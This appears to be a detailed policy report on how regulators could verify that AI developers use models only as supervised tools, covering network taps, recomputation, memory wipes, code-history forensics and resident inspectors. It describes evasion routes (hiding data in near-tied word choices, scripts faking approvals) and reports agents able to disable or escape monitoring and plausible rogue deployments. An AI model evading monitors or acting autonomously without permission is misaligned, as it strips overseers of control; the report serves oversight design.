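| Hidden workload | Share of requests | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents on 2,400 chips | 0.48% | About 620 |
| 30,000 agents on 600 chips | 0.12% | About 2,500 |
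| 100 agents on 8 chips | 0.0016% | About 187,000 |

Even the last number may be manageable, because the fleet of 200,000 chips in Cankaya's example answers about 17 billion requests a day, and the verifier would have to check only about one in 90,000. Checking requests is a big improvement on compute accounting, whose margin of error could hide all three groups.

But the formula applies only when one check is enough to expose a violation, as it is if the hidden agents use a forbidden model or the developer has lied about which model it ran. If the agents use an approved model, every request can pass, no matter how many the verifier checks.

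### Why honest runs can differ

The same model can give different answers to the same question. One reason is that models usually pick each word partly at random, but the developer can record the random numbers and reuse them. The other reason is rounding, which is harder to deal with.

Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001. An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines the pieces can depend on how many other requests it is handling at the time. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, they can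 change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

One solution is to record everything that affects the rounding. Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the developer would need to log only one extra number per step. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic exactly in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but describes his program as an unoptimized proof of concept.

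The other solution is to tolerate small differences. DiFR, a method that Cankaya describes and Amodo is building into a pilot, feeds the recorded answer to the model all at once, which is much faster than generating it again word by word. It then tests statistically whether the model could have produced that answer as claimed. Occasional mismatches between nearly tied words are normal, but a different model would produce more of them, as would a quantized version, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Cankaya says checks of this kind can already give a pass or fail with high statistical confidence.

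Matching outputs don't prove that the chips did all the declared work. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer could declare a job whose outputs it can predict with less computing than the job should take. The outputs would still match, and the developer could use the saved chip time for something else.

The developer could avoid sending confidential data to the isolated cluster by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a model produced an output without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs are slow. In a test that Cankaya reports, one pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds to prove on a single A100, an older AI chip. That might still be fast enough, because the verifier would need to check only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 A100s, working all day, could check a fleet of 200,000 chips.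 If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rule. For a model 100 times larger, he expects the proofs to take about ten times as much computation. Reproducing the rounding exactly inside such a proof is still an open problem.

### How much an undeclared job could send out

A dishonest developer could exploit a check that tolerates small mismatches. When the model rates two words as almost equally likely, the developer could deliberately choose between them and use those choices to send out the results of a secret job.

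*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a way to measure how much information an undeclared job could hide in the outputs. The verifier records commitments to all traffic and picks outputs at random. For each one, the developer has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts the output well. The better the prediction, the less information an undeclared job could have hidden in that output.

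An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A word to which the permitted model gave a probability of 50 percent carries one bit, while a word at 99.9 percent carries about 0.0014 bits, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. The total over a day's output is a rough limit on how much information could have leaked through it. The paper describes the architecture and possible attacks, and sketches a plan for a prototype.

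Signals that bypass the tap, such as radio or fluctuations in the power supply, are hard to eliminate completely, and Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to keep their data rate below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, exporting a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 250 years, but sending forty bug fixes of 2,000 characters each would take about 11 minutes. A limit that would defeat a secret training project might therefore do little to stop a developer from using a secret coding agent.

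### Verifying the model and its output

To check a developer's claim that only approved models run on its chips, the verifier keeps a list of hashes of the approved models' weights. For each sampled request, the isolated cluster confirms that the declared model is on the list and reruns the request on that model. If the developer had used another model, the answers wouldn't match. Cankaya calls the comparison with the list "unambiguous and deterministic", although deciding which models belong on it takes judgment. He also wants the list to cover models used only inside the company.

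Chips could also report which model they have loaded. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a statement about the software it is running with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This is quicker than recomputation and could cover every chip instead of a sample, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the whole supply chain. Cankaya considers such trust unrealistic between rival states, because researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory could sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly undetectable, even with an electron microscope. A national regulator checking a company is in a better position, because the company doesn't make most of its own chips and the regulator may be willing to trust the firm that does. The regulator would still have to prevent the company from tampering with chips after delivery.

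A narrower claim is that a particular model produced a particular output. A regulator investigating a suspicious code change might ask for proof of who or what wrote it. If the developer kept the data for that request, the cluster could rerun it. The proof would apply only to the text that left the pod, and an engineer could have edited that text afterward.

The verifier can repeat the whole computation for both claims, because the inputs, the model and the output pass through or stay on the monitored machines.

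### Why agents pass the same tests

The engineer's overnight agent is an approved model plus a short program that keeps calling it. That program doesn't need an AI chip, so it can run on her laptop or an ordinary server.

An autonomous agent fixing bugs overnight might appear at the tap as 2,000 requests and 2,000 replies. The approved model wrote every reply, so they all pass when the cluster reruns them. A supervised assistant could produce the same traffic if an engineer read and approved each command. The two cases differ in what happened between each reply and the next request, which was outside the monitored area.

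The developer would be easier to catch if it ran the program inside the pod. Only the list of forty bugs would go in, and only the finished fixes would come out. To make the fixes reproducible, the developer would have to give the verifier the program that produced them, and the verifier would see the loop.

The law could require every approved program, such as the chat service or the supervised assistant, to run inside the tapped area, and forbid any outside program from calling a model directly. The cluster could then check the program as well as the model. Cankaya's design already allows lists of approved "scaffolds", his term for the software around a model. The verifier could confirm that the assistant stopped after ten actions and waited for approval, but could not tell whether the approval came from a person or a script imitating one. The rule would also be inconvenient, because many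 coding tools run on the engineer's own machine, close to the files they edit.

### Classifying what the model reads and writes

The verifier could also look for agents in the content of the traffic. Models don't retain earlier requests by themselves, so an agent's software often sends the history of the task each time. A single request from three in the morning might contain an instruction to keep going until all forty bugs were fixed, followed by 300 commands and their results, with no further message from a person. The verifier would also have its own record of when the hashes arrived, which the developer couldn't change.

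Such a check would probably detect an undisguised agent. It could also detect one model instructing another, or an assistant that exceeded its action limit. It would be less reliable against a developer that shortened the histories or generated false approvals, because the classifier's only input is text, which doesn't show who typed it.

Nobody could read millions of transcripts, so another AI model would have to do most of the screening. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Claude but demonstrated it on an easier question. According to Cankaya, it used readings such as power draw and temperature to tell training from ordinary use and to estimate a model's size. In another experimental system, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Its designers warn that someone could manipulate the auditor by planting text in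 the files. Anthropic's Clio already analyzes how customers use Claude and gives staff only high-level summaries. It can detect coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has deliberately not connected it to automated enforcement.

The classifier's false alarms could far outnumber the illegal agents it catches. Suppose one session in 1,000 runs an illegal agent, and the classifier catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of all other sessions. In a sample of 10,000 sessions, it would flag nine illegal agents and about 100 innocent sessions. It would also flag agents that the law allows in safety tests and training runs, so verifiers would have to check each flagged session against the list of exempt uses.

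Someone would eventually have to read at least some of the flagged sessions, which might contain unreleased research, security flaws or an engineer's private questions. The checks would also have to cover customers' conversations, because a developer could run its own agents through an ordinary customer account. Baker and colleagues warn that even storing user data for these checks raises confidentiality concerns, though they see several ways to reduce them. Cankaya's system would keep the data in the developer's building, but he still thinks almost no leakage from the isolated cluster would be acceptable, since even a few bits of information about the models or customers could matter.

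A clean result would not mean that the developer had no agents, because the classifier can examine only traffic that passes a tap. It would miss agents on undeclared chips, agents that use another company's model, and small models running on engineers' own computers. A verifier could say that it found no agents in a random sample of the monitored traffic, which is useful but much weaker than saying there were none.

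### The same tools in "AI 2040: Plan A"

"AI 2040: Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, uses these methods to enforce a different rule: monitored data centers could run existing models but not train new ones. It proposes removing the fast network that connects racks of chips, limiting the slower network, and periodically wiping the chips' memory. Taps and recomputation would confirm that the outputs come from approved models. The plan also discusses zero-knowledge proofs but describes them as requiring too much computation for now.

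Training is easier to rule out than running agents because it usually involves moving huge amounts of data between chips. With a limit of 10 megabytes per second per rack, for example, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day, but 30,000 agents together write only about 6 megabytes of text per second. A data center full of agents running an approved model could comply with the rule against training, so a tool-only rule would need checks that Plan A doesn't.

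### How ready the technology is

Memory wiping, which is still far from routine use, would prevent a developer from keeping a hidden model or the results of secret training on its machines. The verifier would make the developer fill all the memory with data calculated from a random starting number, then ask for pieces from unpredictable places. The time limit would be too short for the developer to recalculate the pieces or fetch them from another machine, so correct answers would show that the memory had no room for anything else.

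In *Memory Wipes*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design filled a single one-terabyte drive, which took about an hour and 35 minutes, and calculated that wiping a system of Nvidia's GB200 chips with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours. That estimate seems to describe one machine in a rack, since Amodo puts the memory of a whole rack at 500 terabytes. Wiping all the machines at once might take no longer. One reader took *Memory Wipes* to show that wiping a rack takes about 24 hours and leaves more than 100 terabytes unwiped, but Amodo didn't measure either figure.

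The reader seems to have arrived at 100 terabytes by taking an entry from Amodo's table of memory that can't be wiped and multiplying it by the number of devices in a rack. Most of that would be spare drive space that a computer can't normally reach. In its text, Amodo expects less than one gibibyte, or about a billion bytes, to remain unwiped.

Amodo estimates that wiping one GB200 machine, excluding its drives, would take about 43 minutes, based on tests with another Nvidia chip, the H200. If the verifier required a wipe every week, the developer would lose about 0.4 percent of its computing time, compared with 14 percent if each wipe took 24 hours. Amodo is therefore looking into keeping the drives separate from the machines. But wiping does little against an agent that saves its progress in the company's code, as a human engineer would.

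Amodo Design is also building a pilot that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the pilot but reports no results from it.

The startup Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, according to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The equipment will check where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. For the last check, Lucid relies on the chips' trusted execution environments. The institute will design its own attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if the system fails.

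So far, Lucid has announced targets, such as estimating the amount of computation from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. Its equipment records statistics about network traffic but not the contents. This helps confidentiality, but it means nobody could later search the prompts for signs of agents. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation within the 18-month project.

Lucid warns that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody knows how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, and that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites a status report in which Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but rated most of the remaining work as not on track. That work includes securing the machines that rerun the jobs and ensuring that taps are installed properly. According to the report, nobody had begun organized attempts to break recomputation.

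Neither company has announced a test for agents. Amodo gives three examples of claims worth proving: that chips aren't being used for training, that they are running a specific model that has passed certain tests, and that training follows an agreed plan. The second example explicitly includes models used for a developer's own research. Both companies are asking governments which claims to work on, so a government considering a tool-only rule could ask them to try to detect an agent that uses an approved model.

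## Examining code history, access permissions and logs

The program that turns a model into an agent can run on a laptop, where no network tap would detect it. But to fix a bug, the agent has to open files, run tests and change code, and software companies keep records of most of that work so they can undo mistakes, investigate break-ins and check bills. A verifier could use these records to find out who started a piece of work and whether a person was present while it was done.

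| Record | What it could show | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and access keys | A program can change shared code without anyone logging in | Companies have long used such accounts to update software and publish releases |
| Code changes | Many changes at all hours under one name | Several people share a release account, or an engineer saves up work and submits it together |
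| Test runs | Dozens of runs, each soon followed by a new edit | A script is testing versions that someone prepared earlier |
| Job submissions | Experiments start one after another overnight, each using the last result | An ordinary search program picks the next settings by formula |
| Tool-call logs (the commands a model issued, and the results) | Hundreds of commands with no approval between them | The run was a registered safety test or part of training |
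| Bills | More model use than the staff could read | The model was labeling documents or screening other models' output |

Tool-call logs are the best evidence, but a developer may not keep them. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should log all internal use of their most capable models and search the logs afterward for misbehavior. It advises outsiders to assume that a company does not do this unless the company says it does. Anthropic has since said that it screens every agent action on its main internal platform, so at least one developer could probably produce such logs.

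### The order of an examination

Inspectors should preserve the records before they ask any questions, because companies routinely delete old logs to save space and an engineer with the right permissions can rewrite the history of a code repository. The developer would copy the repository and the logs of its login system, test servers, job scheduler and model servers. The inspectors would hash the copy on the spot so that they could detect later changes.

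The copy has to include engineers' working versions as well as the shared code, because many teams use squash merging, which combines the dozens of small steps behind a change into one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied public code from 224 organizations and had to exclude those whose practices, such as squash merging, made AI use invisible.

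Next, the inspectors list every non-human account that can change code, start jobs or call models. They could begin with the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose, but would have to check them against the login system's actual settings. They also need to list the access keys people have created under their own names, because a program can use those too.

Distinguishing people from programs takes some judgment. At one software company, bots produced about 38 percent of the entries in the code-review records. To identify them, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, looked for telltale usernames, machine-generated names for working copies, repetitive text and activity confined to one repository, and settled borderline cases by hand.

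Bodkin and colleagues instead counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that coworkers can review before anyone merges them into the shared code. They classed an account as a "fleet operator" if it had at least 300 pull requests merged in any quarter they studied, and found 42 such accounts. But people reviewed only about half of these accounts' changes even in early 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so a busy, lightly reviewed account may just be running an older kind of automation. Individual developers using AI are also getting closer to the threshold. At the company He and colleagues studied, the average developer was opening 44 pull requests a month by April 2026, or about 130 a quarter.

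The inspectors then take a sample of code changes and experiments and trace each one back to a person's instruction, such as a bug report, a message or a prompt. They should also start from the model servers' logs and trace what happened to the output. Otherwise they could miss an agent that worked all night and left its fixes for an engineer to merge in the morning.

If a quarter of all items would fail a check, a random sample of 17 gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, according to Bodkin and colleagues. If 5 percent would fail, the sample must include 90 items. Changes made by hidden agents could be much rarer. If they made up one in 1,000, inspectors would need to trace about 3,000 changes for a 95 percent chance of finding one. At half an hour each, that would take one inspector about nine months. Inspectors would therefore have to choose mostly suspicious changes,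 such as those made at odd hours, with access keys or implausibly fast, and pick the rest at random so that the developer can't learn what to avoid.

Finally, the inspectors compare the results with the declaration. They should be able to trace every change to a declared account that stayed within its permissions, and to a person's instruction or a registered exempt use. An undeclared account is a breach whatever it was doing. A change without an instruction is weaker evidence, since engineers often fix things without being asked, but inspectors should look more closely at a team where this happens constantly.

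### A merge at 3 a.m.

Suppose the sample includes a bug fix that entered the shared code at 3:07 a.m. under the name of an engineer in California. Her company has declared that it uses an AI assistant that stops for approval after at most ten actions and isn't allowed to merge code. This example is invented, but most software companies keep these kinds of records.

The saved change includes her name and a time, but neither is strong evidence, because both come from the computer that saved the change, and its user can set them to anything. The code server's own log is better evidence. It shows that the merge used an access key she had created at 6:51 the previous evening, so a program made the merge.

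The fix was still unfinished at 3 a.m. The test server ran eleven versions of it between 2:12 and 3:05 a.m., and each new version arrived less than a minute after the previous one had failed. Many code servers let an engineer approve a change in the evening and then merge it automatically once the tests pass, which may take hours if there is a queue. That innocent kind of delay would not explain new versions arriving overnight.

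Scheduled automation could also edit code at that hour. It would follow steps written in a file, which the inspector could read and compare with what happened on other nights. But the edits here varied with the error messages, and no scheduled script accounts for them.

A colleague in London, where it was 11 a.m., might have taken over the bug, though he would normally have used his own account. If he had borrowed hers, the login system should show a connection from London, but the edits came from her computer in the California office.

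If she was working late with the permitted assistant, the tool-call log should contain an approval at least every ten actions. Instead, it contains hundreds of actions, and the last human input is a 7:02 p.m. instruction to fix all forty bugs on a list. Her screen locked at 7:04, the door system recorded her leaving at 7:11, and nobody connected to her computer remotely that night. Together, these records are strong evidence of an unattended agent.

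| Record | Unattended agent | Scheduled automation | Colleague in London | Engineer with a permitted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started the work | One instruction, hours earlier | A timer | The colleague, that morning | The engineer, during the session |
| Pattern of edits | Each depends on the last result, with little delay | Follows a script that inspectors can read | Irregular, with pauses | Pauses while she reads |
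| Tool-call log | Many actions, no approvals | No model, or one fixed step | His own approvals, if he used a model | An approval at least every ten actions |
| Signs of a person | None since the evening | None needed | Active session in London | Unlocked computer, typing |

A more careful developer would have been harder to catch. The agent could have left the fix in a private copy for the engineer to merge at 9:05 a.m., and only the test runs and model requests would have shown when the work was done. A script could also have clicked "approve" every few minutes. If the engineer works from home, inspectors have no door records, and a script that moves the mouse can make a computer look much as if someone is using it.

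### Why higher output proves little

A sudden doubling of engineers' code output would be weak evidence that an AI developer is using agents, as the company studied by He and colleagues shows. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity through AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

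Part of that increase came from changes that affected the whole company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting it with how output changed over the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. They are more confident that AI raised output than about the exact amount, because developers chose when to start using it and how much.

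Even a precise estimate wouldn't reveal how many agents were running. The programmers in the study used Cursor and Claude Code, which can both work under close supervision or for long stretches alone, and the study didn't separate these two kinds of use. An AI developer that obeyed a tool-only rule might double its output with supervised assistants. The gain in output can also depend on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

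Other changes at the company might look suspicious. Activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. He and colleagues treat this as a sign that people were working longer, but a verifier could easily have mistaken it for agents at work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, likewise found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Missing reviews are therefore too common to identify an unattended agent.

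Bills for AI use might be more useful than code history. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times. A verifier who looked only at output would have missed most of the growth in AI use. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used nearly three times that $856 monthly figure in a single day in October. A bill of that size would be a good reason to ask for the tool-call logs, though the bill itself wouldn't show whether anyone had approved the actions.

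### Can software recognize an agent's code?

Companies can label AI-written code, and some coding agents add a line to each change identifying themselves as the author. At the company in the productivity study, about 90 percent of pull requests carried an internal AI label by April 2026. In public code, where disclosure is often voluntary, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, which they call a minimum. A developer hiding its agents would remove the labels, so researchers have tried to identify agents by patterns in their behavior.

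Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 public pull requests by five coding agents. It achieved an F1 score of 97.2 percent, which combines the share of cases it caught with the share of its identifications that were correct. But every example came from one of the five agents, so the classifier was tested only on telling them apart, not on telling agents from people. It also missed 43 percent of Claude Code's pull requests, mostly attributing them to other agents.

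A verifier would need to tell whether an agent or a person made each change. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) included 6,618 pull requests labeled as human and reported an F1 score of 0.89 on balanced data, or 0.85 using only the title and description. If the errors fell equally on both groups, the better classifier would wrongly flag about one human change in nine as an agent's. The labels aren't fully reliable either, since at least 5 percent of the "human" pull requests disclosed help from an agent.

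The classifier got almost all of its useful evidence from descriptions and commit messages, the notes that accompany saved changes, and very little from the code itself. An engineer could defeat much of the classifier by writing these notes herself, or by giving the model examples of her own to imitate. A supervised assistant may also write the same code and notes as an unattended one. A classifier like this could help inspectors decide which changes to trace, but it couldn't show that anyone had broken a tool-only rule.

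### Reviewing code with AI

Scher proposes detecting banned research by having an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organizations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. Under a tool-only rule, the system would look for programs that run a model's output and feed the result back to the model, scripts that click "approve", and access keys in places where a model could use them. This would be a better use of automated review than guessing who wrote each line, because the code that turns a model into an agent has a recognizable function.

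Many companies already scan their code automatically for bugs and security flaws, so the basic technology exists. Scher questions whether outsiders could confirm that the right review took place every time, and whether the reviewing model would be competent, resistant to manipulation and honest. A verifier could test the model's competence by planting a few disguised agent programs. Ensuring that the developer submits all of its code is harder, because a short program on an engineer's laptop may never enter the company's repository.

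### Keeping records for inspectors

Scher also suggests requiring organizations to keep records of important activities, including meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs, and to hand over selected records on request. He expects companies to accept this more readily than permanent auditors, but considers the evidence weaker. Inspectors could compare the records with things the company can't easily hide, such as its product releases. If a new product contains a feature with no history of anyone working on it, part of the record is probably missing.

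For a tool-only rule, the most valuable records would be tool-call logs with the time of each human approval. The law could require every internal request, from any computer, to go through a server that keeps such a log. An agent running overnight on an engineer's laptop would then leave a record if it used the company's model. The log would miss a small model running on the laptop, or another company's model that the engineer paid for privately.

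### Monitoring work devices

To find agents running on laptops, a verifier would have to monitor the laptops themselves. Bodkin and colleagues list few ways to track AI use on a local machine: voluntary reporting, internal audits, detailed monitoring, and educated guesses from the output. Scher proposes installing monitoring software on work devices at high-risk organizations. He notes that such software is already widespread in companies and classified government work, but that oversight by outside inspectors would be new.

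Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their time, which could provide related evidence. AI software would classify the activity on researchers' screens as, for example, writing code, prompting an assistant or reviewing its output. A verifier could compare the time spent reviewing with the number of actions approved. If an engineer approved 2,000 actions in a day but had the review window open for only 20 minutes, she spent an average of 0.6 seconds on each.

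Chan and colleagues would report only averages and medians across all researchers. These would hide one careless engineer, so the verifier would need individual figures. The software also can't measure how much thought an engineer gives a plan, since she might consider it on a walk and approve it in seconds when she gets back.

An engineer could avoid these checks by using a personal laptop. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers could work in secured rooms without personal devices, and that the methods employers use to catch people with secret second jobs, such as checking network activity and door records, could also help. These measures might be worth the trouble for a treaty between rival states, but they seem excessive for a domestic tool-only rule unless inspectors already have evidence that someone is evading the logs.

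### Privacy, trade secrets and control of the records

Monitoring software could capture employees' medical appointments, complaints about managers and messages to journalists. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or excessive surveillance. Verifiers could reduce these risks by monitoring the models' accounts first and examining a person's device only when a trace leads to it. Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. But the inspector in the 3 a.m. case also needed to know when the engineer had gone home. The law should limit requests for such information to particular hours and forbid the employer from using the answers for anything else.

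Developers would also object that code and experiment logs contain their most valuable secrets. An automated reviewer could report only possible breaches, as Scher suggests, and inspectors could read the supporting records on the company's premises. Permission lists are also sensitive because they could show an attacker which accounts to steal. Chan and colleagues consider high-level summaries safer to share, such as a statement that AI systems can't change production code on their own. Such a summary would be enough for the public, but an inspector tracing a merge needs the name of the account that made it.

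The hardest objection to answer is that the developer controls the records and could delete a log, alter it or never create it. Any agents it runs might interfere too, since some of OpenAI's agents were able to disable monitoring. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that data collected by companies is hard to verify, and suggest that outside organizations could collect some of it using standard methods.

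To disguise the overnight agent, a developer would have to forge matching records in the code server, test server, login system, model server and bills. That is possible for one night, but doing it every night would take a lot of work and probably several people. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organization's code. A similar ledger for logs, with hashes sent to the verifier every day, would stop the developer from rewriting old entries after learning which ones the inspectors had chosen.

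The hashes would not reveal an entry the developer had left out from the start. If the model server never logged the engineer's overnight session, the incomplete log would still match its hash. To find the gap, the verifier would need a record the developer didn't make, such as a network tap's hashes from that night or an invoice from a cloud company.

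## Placing inspectors inside the company

An inspector with a desk in the building and her own login could look at the model server while a session was running, instead of relying on the developer to log it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began bringing outside evaluators into their companies to find out whether their models misbehave. These evaluators don't check whether the companies run agents, which both do openly. The terms of these arrangements show how much access developers currently accept, but a government could demand more, and older inspectorates are a guide to how much.

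### Residents, auditors and surprise visits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, normally at least two per site. They are federal employees who work at the plant full time. NRC regulations give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and radiation checks, and forbid plant staff from telling others that an inspector has arrived.

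A resident inspector at an AI developer would learn what each team does and how many people it has. She could visit at 9 p.m. or open a live session at 3 a.m. A team can switch off its agents for a week-long inspection but not for a permanent one, so a clean report from a resident inspector would cover months of work.

Resident inspectors still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had taken years to develop, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the plant. Resident inspectors may also grow friendly with the people they inspect, which is one reason to limit how long they stay at one site. The NRC's limit is seven years.

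In a scheduled audit, the auditor arrives on an agreed date to check an agreed list of claims. The yearly audits in Illinois will probably work this way. AVERI, an institute that a former head of policy research at OpenAI launched in January 2026, has proposed a framework for auditing AI developers. It defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

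Scheduled audits can cover past activity, since an auditor who comes in June can read February's logs. But the developer also has until June to delete those logs or move its agents to machines that aren't on the agreed list. The auditor could establish that the surviving records and current permissions match the declaration, but she would be much less able to establish that no one had deleted logs or moved agents before she arrived.

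The best-known right to a surprise visit is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. The convention's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an inspector who visits a team unannounced and asks to see what its models are doing now. This is the hardest kind of inspection to cheat, but a clean result applies only to that team and the period covered by the records the inspector can examine.

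No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Doing so would mean openly accusing another state, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and make the accused state look innocent. A regulator that deals with the same developer every week would probably be similarly reluctant. A tool-only law should therefore have the verifier choose most surprise inspections by lottery, so that a visit does not imply an accusation, and give the verifier a separate right to inspect a team it suspects.

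Resident inspectors could carry out the surprise inspections. They would already have passed the security checks, and their presence in the building would not warn staff of an inspection. Scheduled audits could then cover only the slow work, such as comparing a year of bills with the declaration.

### What does not carry over from reactors and chemical plants

An NRC inspector can see and hear a great deal by walking around a reactor, because its valves, pumps and alarms are in known places. A resident inspector at an AI developer who walked around the office would see people typing, whether they were using models as tools or as agents. The agents might also be running on rented servers elsewhere. Access to the company's computer systems would therefore matter more to this inspector than a desk in its offices.

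The NRC's inspectors also have an easier task than inspectors at an AI developer would. They check that a licensed company is running a declared reactor safely. They don't have to show that the company has no second reactor, which would be hard to hide anyway.

Chemical inspectors do look for things that a state says it doesn't have, but chemicals can leave traces in soil and on equipment long after production stops, so the convention can allow a fairly slow timetable. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and may take up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site. An engineer would need only a few seconds to delete a script that turned a model into an agent.

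The convention also lets the inspected state cover equipment and log off its computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. At an AI developer, that would hide the evidence the inspectors had come for. However, the convention's inspectors can also watch vehicles leaving the site while they wait to enter, and a similar measure would work well at an AI developer. Before anyone learned which team she was going to visit, a software inspector could have the developer freeze all deletions and could take hashes of the logs.

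### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. CNA reports that the two could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and issued them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

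OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. This would be a serious defect in an inspection under a tool-only rule, because readers couldn't tell whether the inspector had found no agents or the developer had removed the paragraph about them.

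An inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that summer had even less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Inspectors enforcing a tool-only rule would have the same problem with a few months of logs. They would probably need their own agents, which the law would have to exempt.

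An outside tester has already spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The report it covers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, drew partly on an embedded exercise to assess "rogue deployments", groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that developers' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. A resident inspector would therefore have to look for agents the developer didn't know about, since even an honest declaration would omit them.

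### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team is the largest of those with published staff numbers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

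Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. Its staff will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can request more access, that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and that Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

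METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample training records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, which Zvi quotes, that this review is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but that depends on further negotiation.

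Goodfire's researchers will use their software to study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that they will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A similar arrangement wouldn't work for a verifier, who would have to report mainly to the government.

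| | NRC resident inspectors | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Normally at least two per site | Two | Six | A team that OpenAI approves |
| Length | Up to seven years per posting | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Whom they may question | Workers, in private | Some technical staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorizes | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
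| What the company may keep from the public | Security and trade secrets | Sensitive details, and the fact that it removed them | Confidential details, but Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential details, and all results on internal-only models |

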